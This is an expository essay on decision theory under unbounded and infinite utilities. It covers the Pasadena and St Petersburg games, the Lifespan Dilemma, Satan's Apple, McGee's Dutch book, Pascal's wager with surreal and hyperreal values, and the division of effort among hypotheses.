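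Term-by-term comparison works well only when the differences have a finite sum. Suppose the agent must give up a million units to choose A over B. A is then worse under each of the first six hypotheses, which have a combined probability of 63/64. But the sum of the differences is still infinite, so the agent chooses A, and it would do the same if it had to give up any other finite amount. The comparison gives a definite choice, but that choice depends entirely on very unlikely hypotheses.

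The method does not rank the two options when the positive and negative differences both have infinite sums, as when A gives rewards under odd-numbered hypotheses and B under even-numbered ones. The order of summation then matters, as it did for the series 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 and so on. Nover and Hájek (2004), in *Vexing expectations*, built the Pasadena game, a coin game, around that series and pointed out that rearranging its terms can produce any total. For example, a rearrangement that totals 2 starts with the gains 1, 1/3, 1/5 and so on until the sum passes 2, which takes eight terms. Subtracting the loss of 1/2 brings it down to 1.52, and thirteen more gains take it past 2 again. Continuing in this way uses every term once, and the total settles on 2 because the terms keep shrinking.

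*Putting Expectations in Order* (2022) argues that decision theory should be sensitive to order. That is more plausible for coin tosses, which happen one after another, than for hypotheses. Even a fixed order doesn't always give a definite total. If the prizes in the St Petersburg game alternate between gains and losses, the terms are 1, −1, 1, −1, ..., and the running total switches between 1 and 0 forever.

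Kenny Easwaran's approach orders outcomes by the size of their payoffs. As Meacham describes it, the agent ignores every outcome whose utility is further from zero than some cut-off, then finds the value the sum approaches as the cut-off rises. This gives the Pasadena game a value of 0.69. But if an action gains 3^n when n is odd and loses 3^n when n is even, the totals are 1.5, −0.75, 2.6, −2.4, 5.2 and so on. They swing more and more widely, so this method fails in the case where rewards grow fastest.

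Relative expectation theory also gives no answer when the two games use different coins. The Petrograd game still seems better than the St Petersburg game, but a lucky run with either coin can now put that game far ahead, so the sum of the differences is undefined. Meacham lines up the outcomes of each game from worst to best and subtracts them in that order, which again gives a difference of 1.

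However, Kosonen's *Tiny probabilities of great value* describes a pair of games that poses a problem for any such comparison. The better game gives 2^n happy lives if a coin first lands heads on toss n, and the worse game gives one life fewer. Suppose people on Earth and on a distant planet can each play either game. If both play the better game using the same dime, they get 2 × 2^n lives in total. If both play the worse game, they can use the dime and a penny: the penny decides which planet gets a single life, and the other planet gets 2 × 2^n − 1. Each planet then has exactly the chances that the worse game offers, but the total is again 2 × 2^n. An agent that compared the games one planet at a time might give up half a life on each planet to swap the worse game for the better one. It would end up with the same total as before, minus the one life it gave up.

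### The descent as a series of trades

So far the agent has made one choice from a menu. The agent can also move to ever lower probabilities by accepting a series of offers, each of which looks better than what it already has. A well-known example is the Lifespan Dilemma, which Yudkowsky devised in 2009 from an argument by Wei Dai.

The agent starts with an 80 percent chance of living for 10^(10^10) years and a 20 percent chance of dying within the hour. For a penny, it can exchange this for a 79.99992 percent chance of living for 10^(10^(10^10)) years. The trade reduces its chance of survival by one millionth of its value, and the new lifespan has 10^(10^10) zeros instead of ten billion. The next trade is free and again offers a far longer life for a slightly lower chance of survival, and so on. In *Lifespan Dilemma*, steven0461 and Yudkowsky describe the result as near-certain death, with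 perhaps a 1 in 10^1000 chance of an unimaginably long life.

This takes about 2.3 billion trades, which is the k for which 0.8 × 0.999999^k = 1/10^1000. Almost all of the fall in the agent's chance of survival happens in the first ten million trades. The chance is 79.9 percent after a thousand trades, 29 percent after a million, and less than 0.004 percent after ten million.

A person who had made all these trades would probably pay another penny to get the original gamble back, and would end up two cents poorer with the gamble they started with. An agent that maximises expected utility would keep the last gamble, because if it valued each gamble above the one before, it values the last above the first. It would then almost certainly die within the hour.

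Kosonen tells a shorter version, in which the devil visits someone with one year left to live. He offers ten happy years with a probability of 0.999, and immediate death otherwise. Then he offers a hundred years with a probability of 0.999^2, and so on. After 50,000 trades, the person has less than a 1 in 10^21 chance of living for 10^50,000 years. Stopping after ten trades would have given them ten billion years with a probability of more than 0.99. The devil needs far fewer trades than the merchant in the Lifespan Dilemma because each one removes a thousandth of the remaining chance of survival instead of a millionth, and because the final probability isn't nearly as low.

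If utility is proportional to years of life, each of the devil's trades multiplies expected utility by 9.99. An agent may stop trading if each extra year adds less utility than the last. Suppose death has a utility of 0, one year has a utility of 1, and each tenfold increase in years adds 1. After k trades, the expected utility is (k + 1) × 0.999^k, which is highest at about 1,000 trades. This agent stops with a 37 percent chance of living for about 10^1000 years. So an agent that maximizes expected utility can have a definite stopping point even when its utility has no upper limit.

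The merchant's offers in the Lifespan Dilemma would tempt this agent much further, because they enormously increase the number of tenfold steps. An agent with even more sharply diminishing returns might gain one unit of utility each time a trade adds another layer to the tower of exponents. That agent would stop after about a million trades, with a 29 percent chance of survival. But the merchant could then offer a tower with 10↑↑10 layers in exchange for a ten-billionth of the agent's remaining chance of survival, and the agent would accept. With an unbounded utility function, some longer lifespan always makes up for the next small loss of probability. steven0461 and Yudkowsky conclude that rejecting the final gamble seems to require either a bounded utility function or a different decision rule. Beckstead and Thomas turned this kind of sequence into a trilemma, which the section on ceilings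 discusses.

Whether there is a best option also depends on whether the offers ever end. If the agent knows that the devil will make exactly 50,000 offers, and the agent's utility is proportional to years, then under expected utility theory the best option is to take the last offer, however unlikely that gamble is to succeed. If the offers never end, no stopping point is best, and an agent that accepts every offer never gets to live any of the years it was promised.

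### When every step looks right and the whole is a loss

Arntzenius and colleagues illustrate the conflict between choosing well at each step and choosing well overall with a puzzle called Satan's Apple. Satan has cut an apple into infinitely many pieces and lets Eve take as many as she likes. If she takes infinitely many, God expels her from the Garden of Eden. In Meacham's version, the pieces add 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on to Eve's utility, and expulsion subtracts 10. Satan offers the pieces faster and faster, so Eve decides on all of them within two minutes.

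Eve does better to take any given piece, whatever she does with the others. If she takes only finitely many others, the piece adds to her utility without losing her Eden. If she takes infinitely many others, she will lose Eden anyway and might as well have the extra apple. This is true of every piece, so she takes them all and ends up with 1 − 10 = −9. She could have had 0 by taking none, or almost 1 by taking the first twenty.

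The philosopher Vann McGee constructed a betting version in *An airtight Dutch book* (1999). A Dutch book is a set of bets that an agent finds acceptable but that together guarantee a loss. In McGee's version, someone tosses a fair coin until it lands tails, and the agent can accept or refuse each of an infinite series of bets. The table gives the payoffs in utility, following Yudkowsky's *Trust in Bayes*.

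| | First tails on toss 1 | On toss 2 | On toss 3 | On toss 4 | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/16 | |
| Bet 1 | −1 | +3 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Bet 2 | 0 | −4 | +9 | 0 | 0.125 |
| Bet 3 | 0 | 0 | −10 | +21 | 0.0625 |
| Bet 4 (+45 on toss 5) | 0 | 0 | 0 | −22 | 0.03125 |
| All bets | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Every bet has a positive expected utility. But no matter when the first tails comes, the loss on one bet is one unit more than the gain on the bet before, so an agent that accepts them all is certain to lose 1. The expected utility of accepting them all is therefore −1, even though the expected utilities of the individual bets add up to 0.5.

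McGee's bets resemble the pursuit of ever less likely hypotheses. An agent that accepts only the first twenty will almost certainly lose 1, but it has a chance of about 1 in 2 million of winning 3,145,725. The twenty-first bet replaces that prize with one about twice as large and half as likely. Each later bet does the same, so an agent that accepts every bet cannot win on any toss.

McGee concluded that a rational agent's utility function must be bounded. Yudkowsky disagreed, and argued that the right decision about infinitely many bets needn't be the limit of the right decisions about finitely many. He also suggested payoffs of −1 and +6, then −6 and +20, then −20 and +56, so that each bet adds exactly one unit of expected utility. The choice then amounts to naming a number, and an agent can simply name one. Neel Krishnaswami objected in the comments that such an agent no longer chooses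 by expected utility. The objection has some force, because a larger number always has higher expected utility, so an agent can't use expected utility alone to settle on one.

A ceiling on utility prevents McGee's bets, which soon require prizes above it, but not all such problems. Eve's problem arises even though her utility always lies between −10 and 1. In another example, from Yudkowsky, an agent whose utility can't exceed 1 has half a unit today and can exchange it for 0.75 tomorrow, then for 0.875 the day after, and so on. If it always waits, it gets nothing. With a ceiling, though, the agent can eventually stop and lose very little. If it collects after twenty days, it gives up less than a millionth of a unit, whereas an agent with no ceiling may always have far more to gain by waiting.

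### Whether expected utility can justify stopping

Arntzenius and colleagues replied to Satan's argument by asking what Eve is choosing. If she decides about all the pieces at once, her options are complete plans, such as "take the first million and no more". Each piece is worth taking whatever she does with the others, but it doesn't follow that she should take every piece. This would follow if she had finitely many plans, because one of them would have to be best, and it would have to include every piece that is always worth taking. But Eve has infinitely many plans, and none is best. Taking every piece is worse than taking none, so expected utility gives her a reason to stop somewhere, but no reason to stop at any particular piece.

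If Eve decides about one piece at a time, she can get the same result by binding herself, which means making a commitment she can't later undo. She might commit at the start to a million pieces. A plan she can revise won't work, because piece 1,000,001 will look as worthwhile as the others did. The binding also has to be perfectly reliable. Arntzenius and colleagues credit Jamie Dreier with the observation that even if Eve had only a 1 in 10 million chance of taking each later piece, independently of the others, she would be certain to take infinitely many.

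If Eve can't bind herself, what she should do depends on how she thinks her present choice will affect later ones. Suppose that taking the first piece makes her more likely to take infinitely many. In Meacham's numbers, the piece is worth 0.5 and expulsion is a loss of 10, so she should refuse the piece if taking it raises the probability of expulsion by more than five percentage points. For the tenth piece, an increase of about a hundredth of a percentage point would be enough reason to refuse. But if she is sure that her present choice won't affect later ones, she should take every piece, even though she can foresee the result. Arntzenius and colleagues accept this conclusion, and say that Eve suffers because she can't bind herself, not because she is irrational.

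Meacham rejects this defence. He thinks a theory of choice can be at fault even when its bad results affect only agents that can't bind themselves. Bartha, Barker and Hájek point out in *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg* that Eve is vulnerable to a money pump, a series of trades that leaves her worse off, even though her preferences have no obvious defect. They argue that if neither binding nor a better account of deliberation can solve this problem, then vulnerability to a money pump doesn't prove that an agent is irrational.

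Knowing whether the agent chooses whole plans or single steps, and whether it can stick to a plan, helps more in predicting its behaviour than knowing who is right about rationality. The effort each step takes matters too. If the time and trouble of accepting a piece of apple lowers Eve's utility by 0.001, she has a good reason to stop after the ninth piece, because the tenth is worth slightly less than that. In the running example with R(n) = 3^n, suppose that each move between hypotheses takes 1,000 from the agent's reward. An agent that looks only one step ahead will stay with hypothesis 1, since moving to hypothesis 2 would add just 0.75. An agent that looks 24 steps ahead will see that hypothesis 25 is worth 25,251, which leaves 1,251 after the deductions for all 24 moves. Every further move adds more than it takes away, so no fixed deduction will give this agent a reason to stop.

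## Check whether any reward is infinite

The problems so far have come from infinitely many finite rewards. A single infinite reward is also a problem, because any hypothesis that promises one with probability above zero can give an action infinite expected utility.

A utility function can allow infinite rewards even if no infinite value appears in its definition. For example, if an agent adds up its utility over an endless future and gives every day equal weight, one unit a day comes to an infinite total. If the agent instead gives each day 1 percent less weight than the day before, the same stream is worth 100 units.

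Pascal's wager is the standard example. *Waging War on Pascal's Wager* (Hájek, 2003) sets it out as a table in which f₁, f₂ and f₃ are finite utilities. Wagering for God means living in a way that fosters belief, since people may not be able to believe at will.

| | God exists | God does not exist |
|---|---|---|
| Wager for God | ∞ | f₂ |
| Wager against God | f₁ | f₃ |

Let p be the probability that God exists. Wagering for God has an expected utility of ∞ × p + f₂ × (1 − p), which is infinite. Wagering against God has an expected utility of f₁ × p + f₃ × (1 − p), which is finite. The calculation assumes that infinity stays the same when multiplied by any positive number or increased by any finite one. The agent should therefore wager for God whether p is 1/2 or 1 in 10^1000, and whatever finite goods it has to give up, so it seems likely to fixate on the infinite reward.

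### Why the agent may be indifferent

Hájek objects that the same arithmetic makes other actions just as good. Suppose the agent tosses a coin and wagers for God only if it lands heads. Half of infinity is still infinity, so the coin toss has the same expected utility as the wager. So does a plan to wager for God only if a certain lottery ticket wins. Richard Jeffrey had made a similar point in the 1980s, and Antony Duff had already applied it to every course of action, since a person might come to believe in God whatever they do. An agent that ignores the question and goes out for a beer still has some chance of ending up wagering for God, and any chance above zero gives going out for a beer infinite expected utility too.

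If the coin lands tails, the agent still has some chance of turning to God later, so its expected utility is still infinite and no lower than if it had wagered outright.

An agent that reasons this way doesn't fixate on anything, because it rates all its actions as equally good, except any that it is certain will not lead to the infinite reward. Many philosophers think a rational agent should never be certain of anything that logic doesn't guarantee. The agent's choice then depends on how it breaks ties, for example by taking the first action on its list.

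Bartha (2007), in *Taking Stock of Infinite Value*, explains why the usual justification for maximising expected utility fails when a reward is infinite. That justification is a theorem about agents whose preferences satisfy certain axioms. One axiom requires an agent choosing between two gambles for the same prizes to prefer the one with the better chance of the better prize. But if heaven has infinite value, a 1 percent chance of it has the same expected utility as a 99 percent chance. An agent that treats the two as equal violates the axiom, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

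### The likeliest infinite reward

In 1994, George Schlesinger proposed a rule for breaking such ties, which Hájek quotes: "try and increase the probability of obtaining the prospective prize". The agent should choose the action most likely to bring the infinite reward, so the rule excludes the coin toss and the beer. Hájek also describes a fuller version with two tiers of value, in which the agent considers finite rewards only when the actions have exactly the same chance of bringing the infinite one.

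When the rewards are infinite, Schlesinger's rule makes the agent favor more likely hypotheses. Suppose every hypothesis in the running example promises the same infinite reward. Backing hypothesis n gives a 1/2^n chance of getting it, so the agent backs hypothesis 1. No other hypothesis promises a larger reward to make up for its lower probability.

An infinite reward can stop the agent from moving to ever less likely hypotheses. With R(n) = 3^n, the next hypothesis always has a higher expected reward. But if hypothesis 5 promises an infinite reward instead of 243, the agent backs it, at a probability of 1 in 32, and ignores the rest of the list. The agent settles on the most likely hypothesis that promises an infinite reward, even if it is far less likely than others that promise finite ones. If only hypothesis 40 and later ones promise infinite rewards, the agent gives everything to hypothesis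 40, which has a probability of about 1 in 1.1 trillion.

In most decisions, several hypotheses can favour the same action, and their probabilities add up. Suppose one hypothesis, with a probability of 1 percent, predicts the infinite reward for action a, and three others, with probabilities of 0.4 percent each, predict it for action b. The agent chooses b because it has a 1.2 percent chance of success, even though the most likely hypothesis favours a.

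An agent following Schlesinger's rule is in effect maximising a bounded utility function that is 1 for the infinite reward and 0 for everything else. How much the less likely hypotheses matter in total therefore depends on how quickly the probabilities fall. In the running example, hypothesis 1 has a probability of 1/2, all the others together have the same, and those after the twentieth together have less than 1 in a million. If each probability were instead nine tenths of the one before, starting at 0.1, the hypotheses after the first would have a combined probability of 0.9. Either way, the total can't diverge, because probabilities never add up to more than 1.

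The rule gives finite goods almost no influence. If action b has a 1.2 percent chance of the infinite reward and action a has a 1.2000001 percent chance, the agent chooses a, however large the finite loss. Exact ties are rare, so the agent's behaviour may depend on the last decimal places of probabilities that nobody can estimate that precisely.

The many-gods objection to Pascal's wager goes back to Denis Diderot in the eighteenth century and is based on rival sources of infinite reward. If the rival rewards are equal, Bartha recommends backing the most probable god. If an agent gives 2 percent probability to a god who rewards only atheists and 1 percent in total to gods who reward only believers, it should be an atheist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Pascal's Wager* also mention a source that isn't a god, "supreme pleasure machines" that would give everyone infinite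 utility whatever they believed. Such a hypothesis adds the same amount to every action's chance of infinite reward, so it doesn't affect the choice.

### Relative utilities

Bartha thought Schlesinger's rule was right but would look ad hoc unless it came from a general theory of preferences. His theory replaces the utility of a single outcome with a ratio. The relative utility of A to B is how much better A is than a fallback outcome Z, divided by how much better B is than Z. If Z has a utility of 0, A has 5 and B has 10, the relative utility is 0.5.

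A is infinitely good relative to B if the agent would give up B for any chance of A, however small, even though it gets Z if it loses. This definition depends only on choices between gambles, so we can use it to test a given agent. If the agent would keep B when the chance of A was low enough, A is only finitely better than B for that agent.

For Pascal's wager, Bartha measures every outcome relative to the best one, salvation, so salvation has a value of 1 and everything else 0. If God exists with probability q, wagering for God is worth q and tossing a coin to decide is worth q/2, so Schlesinger's rule follows from maximising expected relative utility. Differences among earthly goods disappear from this calculation, but measuring the outcomes relative to an earthly good brings them back.

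The theory keeps the axiom about better chances but drops the continuity axiom. Under continuity, if an agent prefers A to B and B to C, then some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to it as B. No such gamble exists for an agent that would trade any earthly good for any chance of salvation. Bartha concedes that Pascal's argument doesn't apply to someone who wouldn't make that trade. His theory describes how an agent with such preferences can choose consistently, but it doesn't give anyone else a reason to adopt those preferences.

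### Infinities of different sizes

Another way to distinguish the wager from the coin toss is to use a richer number system. The surreal numbers, which John Conway introduced in the 1970s, include an infinite number ω that is larger than every ordinary number. They also include ω/2, which is infinite but smaller than ω. Hájek showed that if salvation is worth ω, the coin toss is worth about half as much as the wager, so the two no longer tie.

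Bartha pointed out that Hájek hadn't shown why an agent should maximise expected utility when utilities are surreal. Chen and Rubio (2020), in *Surreal Decisions*, addressed this gap by proving a representation theorem, which links maximising expected utility to conditions on an agent's preferences. They also showed that their theory respects dominance reasoning with infinite values, so an agent should prefer an action that is better in some states of the world and worse in none.

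However, a number system that can distinguish infinite rewards also allows some to be infinitely larger than others. Bartha imagines two gods who offer believers an endless life, Argle with large but finite happiness at every moment and Bargle with infinite happiness at every moment. If Argle's reward is worth ω and Bargle's is worth ω², an agent that maximises surreal expected utility backs Bargle at any ordinary probability above zero. At 1 in a trillion, for example, Bargle's expected reward is ω² divided by a trillion, which is still infinitely more than ω.

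This brings back unlimited descent. Suppose hypothesis n in the running example promises ω^n. The bets are then worth ω/2, ω²/4, ω³/8 and so on, each infinitely better than the one before. When R(n) = 3^n, the agent would stop descending if the probabilities fell as fast as 1/4^n, but here faster-falling probabilities don't help, because ω^(n+1) times any ordinary positive probability is more than ω^n.

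Infinitesimal probabilities could keep the expected value of an infinite reward finite. If ω is infinite, and hypothesis n has a probability of 1/ω^n and promises ω^n, every bet has an expected value of 1. Hájek credits Graham Oppy with suggesting that someone might give God's existence an infinitesimal probability, and adds that this might suit an agent who considers infinitely many possible gods and has no reason to favour any of them. But the probability has to be small enough for the reward, since a 1/√ω chance of ω is still worth √ω, which is infinite. A universal prior gives every computable hypothesis an ordinary positive probability, so an infinite reward would still have infinite expected value.

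The agent also stops moving to less likely hypotheses if one promises a reward of the highest order and none promises more. For example, if the highest reward is ω^40 and only hypothesis 40 promises it, the agent acts on hypothesis 40 and stays with it. If several hypotheses promise that reward, the agent chooses the action with the highest total probability of getting it, as under Schlesinger's rule.

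Hájek doubts that there could be a natural highest order, since every infinite number is tiny compared with some other. He considers whether people may be able to enjoy only so much, and replies that God could have given them a greater capacity. This is a serious problem for Pascal, who thought salvation was the best possible thing. It matters less for predicting an agent with a given utility function, since that function may have a highest value.

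Bartha suggests a different way to stop the descent. An agent that treats Bargle's reward as infinitely better than Argle's, with an ordinary mortal life as the fallback, would have to give up a certain eternity of happiness for a tiny chance of a better one. It would almost certainly end up with only a mortal life. Bartha thinks it more reasonable to refuse. Under his Parallax Postulate, if a reward is already infinitely good compared with an ordinary life, the agent won't accept any extra risk of an ordinary life to get something better.

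An agent that accepts the postulate chooses between Argle and Bargle by probability alone. Among the first 40 hypotheses in the graded example, it backs hypothesis 1, while an agent that rejects the postulate backs hypothesis 40. Bartha supports the postulate mainly by appealing to intuition, and says that nobody has to accept it. The case for it also depends on the fallback. Bartha thinks an angel who is already immortal, and risks nothing worse than staying that way, can reasonably back Bargle whatever the probabilities.

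### Infinite losses

Now suppose that each god rewards believers with an infinite gain and punishes everyone else with an infinite loss.

| | Argle exists | Bargle exists | Neither exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wager for Argle | ∞ | −∞ | finite |
| Wager for Bargle | −∞ | ∞ | finite |
| Wager against both | −∞ | −∞ | finite |

The expected utility of wagering for Argle is now ∞ − ∞, which has no value in the simple arithmetic of infinity. If it had a value x, adding 5 to the first infinity would change the answer to x + 5, but adding 5 to infinity changes nothing, so x would have to equal x + 5. We also can't break ties by choosing the action with the best chance of the infinite reward, because an action with a better chance of heaven may also have a greater risk of hell.

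Surreal numbers do give an answer if the gains and losses have definite sizes. Suppose Argle has a probability of 1 percent and Bargle 0.4 percent, and every infinite gain is worth ω and every infinite loss −ω. Leaving out finite terms, wagering for Argle is worth 0.01ω − 0.004ω = 0.006ω, and wagering for Bargle is worth −0.006ω. But if Bargle's punishment is five times as bad, wagering for Argle is worth 0.01ω − 0.02ω = −0.01ω and Bargle becomes the better choice, so knowing that both punishments are infinite isn't enough to predict what the agent will do.

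Bartha handles infinite losses by using damnation as the baseline for comparing outcomes. If two gods, Argle and Bargle, both reward believers and punish unbelievers, his agent wagers for the more probable one. Now suppose that Bargle punishes nobody, and that Argle has a probability of 0.1 percent and Bargle 10 percent. Under the Parallax Postulate, every outcome other than damnation is about equally good, so the agent wagers for Argle to avoid a 1 in 1,000 risk of hell. Without the postulate, it wagers for Bargle, who offers a hundred times the chance of heaven. An agent that accepts the postulate can therefore fixate on an unlikely threat, even when a much more likely hypothesis promises an infinite reward.

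### Infinite values for divergent sums

An action can have infinite expected utility even when every possible reward is finite, as in the St Petersburg game. Ord (2025), in *Evaluating the Infinite*, gives such actions more precise values using the hyperreal numbers, another system with infinite and infinitesimal numbers. A hyperreal number represents an endless sequence of ordinary numbers, and ω represents the sequence 1, 2, 3 and so on. To evaluate an infinite sum, Ord takes the hyperreal number that represents its running totals. The running totals of 1 + 1 + 1 + ... are 1, 2, 3 and so on, so the sum is ω. Likewise, 2 + 2 + 2 + ... is 2ω, so an eternity with two units of happiness a day is twice as good as one with a single unit a day.

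Ord values a gamble by adding up the contributions to its expected utility in order of payoff, from 1 to 2 to 3 and so on. The St Petersburg game can pay only 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, and each of these payoffs contributes 1. The running totals are 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 2, 3 and so on, and payoffs up to a million contribute only 19. The total for payoffs up to N is the base-2 logarithm of N, rounded down, so the game's value is log₂ ω, rounded down. This is infinite but far smaller than ω, so an agent using Ord's values would trade the game for a 1 in a trillion chance of a reward worth ω.

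The same method can rank actions with faster-growing payoffs. In the running example, an action that pays 3^n if hypothesis n is true has a value of roughly ω^0.37. An action that pays 10^n has a value of roughly ω^0.70, which is infinitely larger. Payoffs of 100^n and 1,000^n give exponents of about 0.85 and 0.90. The exponent gets closer to 1 as payoffs grow faster, but never reaches it.

Unlimited descent can therefore happen even when no reward is worth as much as ω. Suppose hypothesis 1 promises a ticket for the gamble that pays 3^n, hypothesis 2 promises a ticket for the one that pays 10^n, and each later hypothesis promises a ticket for a gamble whose payoffs grow faster still. Every ticket is worth less than ω, but each is infinitely better than the last, so the agent always prefers the next hypothesis. A ceiling of ω stops the descent only if some hypothesis promises a reward of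 the highest order.

Ord's values avoid Hájek's original objection, since a 1 in a million chance of ω is worth a millionth of ω. But the values depend on the order in which the agent adds up the contributions. If it adds them toss by toss in the St Petersburg game, instead of payoff by payoff, the running totals are 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the game is worth ω. Ord chooses the payoff order and acknowledges that other orders can give incompatible values.

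Some values also depend on a choice made in constructing the hyperreals. Two sequences represent the same number if they agree at a "large" set of positions, and mathematicians have some freedom to choose which infinite sets count as large. For example, the running totals of 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + ... are 1, −1, 2, −2 and so on, so the sum is about ω/2 if the odd positions count as large and −ω/2 if the even positions do. Ord treats claims that depend on this choice as indeterminate, so an action with this expected utility is neither clearly better nor clearly worse than doing nothing.

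The choice can even reverse an easy comparison. The Petrograd game always pays one unit more than the St Petersburg game, but if the positions 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on count as a large set, Ord's payoff-by-payoff sum makes the Petrograd game infinitesimally worse. Ord recognises that his method handles changes in payoffs badly, and suggests arranging the outcomes from worst to best and summing over probabilities instead. This resembles Meacham's way of comparing the two games, and it ranks the Petrograd game higher.

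Richer number systems don't remove the paradoxes of infinite lotteries either. Suppose a lottery has infinitely many equally likely tickets, with infinitely many winners and infinitely many losers. Even if each ticket has probability 1/ω, which seems to let the equal probabilities add up to 1, the chance of winning depends on the order in which the tickets are listed. It is about 2/3 if the list has two winners for every loser, and about 1/3 if the same tickets are listed with two losers for every winner. An agent considering infinitely many equally likely gods would have the same problem unless the gods came in some natural order.

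Ord admits that his value for the St Petersburg game is higher than anything the game can pay, which leads to another paradox. An agent using that value would trade any finite good for a ticket, although every ticket pays a finite prize. If it won 1,024 units, or even 2^1000, it would give them up to play again. If it were offered another ticket each time, it would never keep a prize.

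## Work out how the agent divides its effort

Most agents can divide their time, money or computing power among several hypotheses, although in most of the examples so far the agent has had to back only one. A ranking of the hypotheses doesn't show how an agent will divide its effort. Kitcher's *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990) imagines that one morning in 1787 the evidence favoured the phlogiston theory of combustion over Lavoisier's new chemistry by 0.51 to 0.49, and that an experiment at noon reversed the figures. If every chemist always worked on the better-supported theory, they would all switch soon after noon. Kitcher thought this would be a bad way to run the community, because some chemists should work on each theory when the evidence is so close.

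How an agent divides its effort among hypotheses depends on the returns to effort, meaning how much each extra hour or dollar improves its chance of collecting a reward.

### Returns to effort

Let each hypothesis have a weight w equal to its probability times its reward. If the agent gives a hypothesis a share x of its effort and the hypothesis is true, the agent collects the reward with probability f(x). The agent's expected reward is the sum of w × f(x) over all hypotheses, and the agent chooses the shares that maximize this sum.

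With constant returns, f(x) = x. Suppose two hypotheses have weights 3 and 2. Giving a share x to the first yields 3x + 2(1 − x) = 2 + x, which is highest when x = 1. The agent therefore puts all its effort into the hypothesis with the largest weight, even if another weight is almost as large. It does this whether the leading hypothesis is likely or wildly speculative, so giving everything to one hypothesis isn't by itself a sign of a bad prior.

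Now suppose that returns diminish, with f(x) = √x. A quarter of the effort gives half the chance of success. At the best division, the agent can't gain by moving a little effort from one hypothesis to another, so the last bit of effort must add the same expected reward everywhere. For a hypothesis with weight w, extra effort adds w/(2√x) per unit. If this is equal for all hypotheses, √x is proportional to w, and x is proportional to w². With weights 3 and 2, the shares are 9/13 and 4/13. The expected reward is √13, or about 3.61, compared with 3 for giving everything to the first hypothesis.

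More generally, if f(x) = x^a for some a between 0 and 1, the shares are proportional to w^(1/(1−a)). If results grow with the logarithm of effort, the shares are proportional to w itself.

| Returns to effort | Shares proportional to | Share for weight 3 | Share for weight 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | all to the largest | 100% | 0% |
| x^0.9 | w^10 | 98% | 2% |
| √x | w² | 69% | 31% |
| log x | w | 60% | 40% |

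Which of these curves applies is an empirical question. In *Rational allocation of resources to scientific research*, the philosopher Patrick Suppes modeled the division of a research budget with logarithmic returns, an assumption he called "idealized but not wholly unrealistic".

### Dividing effort in the running example

The figures that follow are new calculations on the running example, not results from the literature. They all use square-root returns.

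If every hypothesis promises the same finite reward, the weights are proportional to 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and their squares to 1/4, 1/16, 1/64 and so on. The squares sum to 1/3, so hypothesis 1, the most likely, gets 75 percent of the effort even though its probability is only 1/2. Hypothesis 2 gets about 19 percent and hypothesis 3 about 5 percent.

If R(n) = 3^n and the agent counts only the first N hypotheses, as in the truncated calculation earlier, the weights are 1.5^n and their squares are 2.25^n. Hypothesis N gets about 56 percent of the effort, and the last three hypotheses together get about 91 percent. These percentages are nearly the same for N = 10 and N = 20. But when N rises from 10 to 20, hypothesis 10's share falls from 56 percent to less than 0.02 percent, and the 91 percent goes to hypotheses 18, 19 and 20, which have a combined probability of about 1 in 150,000. So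 an agent with diminishing returns can still put most of its effort into a few hypotheses that become ever less likely as N rises.

If the agent counts every hypothesis, no formula gives the shares, because the squares of the weights have no finite sum. Backing any one hypothesis has a finite expected reward, but giving each hypothesis n a share of 1/2^n makes the expected reward infinite, because its terms are about 1.06^n. Many other divisions also have infinite expected reward, so expected utility can't rank these divisions against each other.

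When the reward is 2^n/n, dividing effort keeps the agent's expected reward finite. The weights are 1/n and their squares sum to about 1.64, so a best division exists. It gives hypothesis 1 about 61 percent of the effort and has an expected reward of about 1.28. An action that gives the full reward under every hypothesis still has a divergent expected value, as the first check showed.

Suppose the infinite rewards are equal and the agent breaks ties by maximising its probability of getting one. It then maximises the sum of each hypothesis's probability times √x, so the most likely hypothesis again gets 75 percent of the effort. If only hypothesis 40 and later ones promise infinite rewards, hypothesis 40 gets 75 percent, the later ones share the rest, and the first 39 get nothing.

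### When some hypotheses get nothing

With square-root returns and finite rewards, every hypothesis with positive weight gets some effort, because the first small amount of effort is extremely productive. Other return curves produce a cut-off, below which a hypothesis gets no effort. The mathematician Bernard Koopman studied such cut-offs for the US Navy in the 1940s, in searches for enemy submarines and downed pilots. His 1953 paper, *The Optimum Distribution of Effort*, treated the general problem of dividing limited effort between two tasks.

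*A Survey of Allocation Models in Search Theory* (Engler, 1970) derives the result for an object in one of two regions. The searcher moves at random and so covers some ground twice. If the searcher sweeps x times the area of the region that contains the object, the chance of finding it is 1 − e^(−x). That chance is 63 percent when x is 1 and 95 percent when x is 3.

When the regions are equal in size and the searcher can sweep an area as large as one of them, the less likely region gets no effort if the odds against it are more than e to 1, or about 2.7 to 1. With three times the effort, it gets none only if the odds are more than e³ to 1, or about 20 to 1. A searcher that can put in more effort therefore also looks in less likely places.

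In the running example, weights can replace probabilities. If all the rewards are equal and the total effort is 1, hypothesis 1 gets 85 percent, hypothesis 2 gets 15 percent and the rest get nothing. With R(n) = 3^n and twenty hypotheses, hypothesis 20 gets 70 percent and hypothesis 19 gets 30 percent. The cut-off now excludes the eighteen most likely hypotheses, including the one with a probability of 1/2.

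Kitcher used the same curve for a group of N chemists who can each use one of two methods to find the structure of a molecule. If n chemists use a method, its chance of success is p(1 − e^(−kn)), where p is the chance with unlimited effort and k measures how quickly the method responds to extra workers. If p₁ is the value of p for the better method and p₂ for the worse one, the group should use both when ln p₁ − ln p₂ is less than kN. For example, with p₁ = 0.6, p₂ = 0.3 and k = 0.1, a group of six should all use the better method. A group of twenty should put 13 or 14 chemists on the better method and the rest on the worse one, which gives a 59 percent chance of success, compared with 52 percent if all twenty used the better method.

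Kitcher also considered methods that make little progress until enough people work on them. Suppose a project needs twice the agent's entire budget to reach its full potential. On Kitcher's S-shaped curve, the whole budget achieves half of that potential, but half the budget achieves only about 16 percent. Splitting the budget evenly between two equal projects would therefore achieve less than spending it all on one. An agent facing returns like these has a good reason to put its whole budget into the hypothesis with the largest weight, even if that hypothesis is speculative.

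Engler cites the operations researcher Jacques de Guenin's warning that the exponential curve suits military searches but not prospecting for minerals or oil. Anyone predicting what an agent will do therefore needs evidence about the returns to its particular projects, especially to the first and last units of effort.

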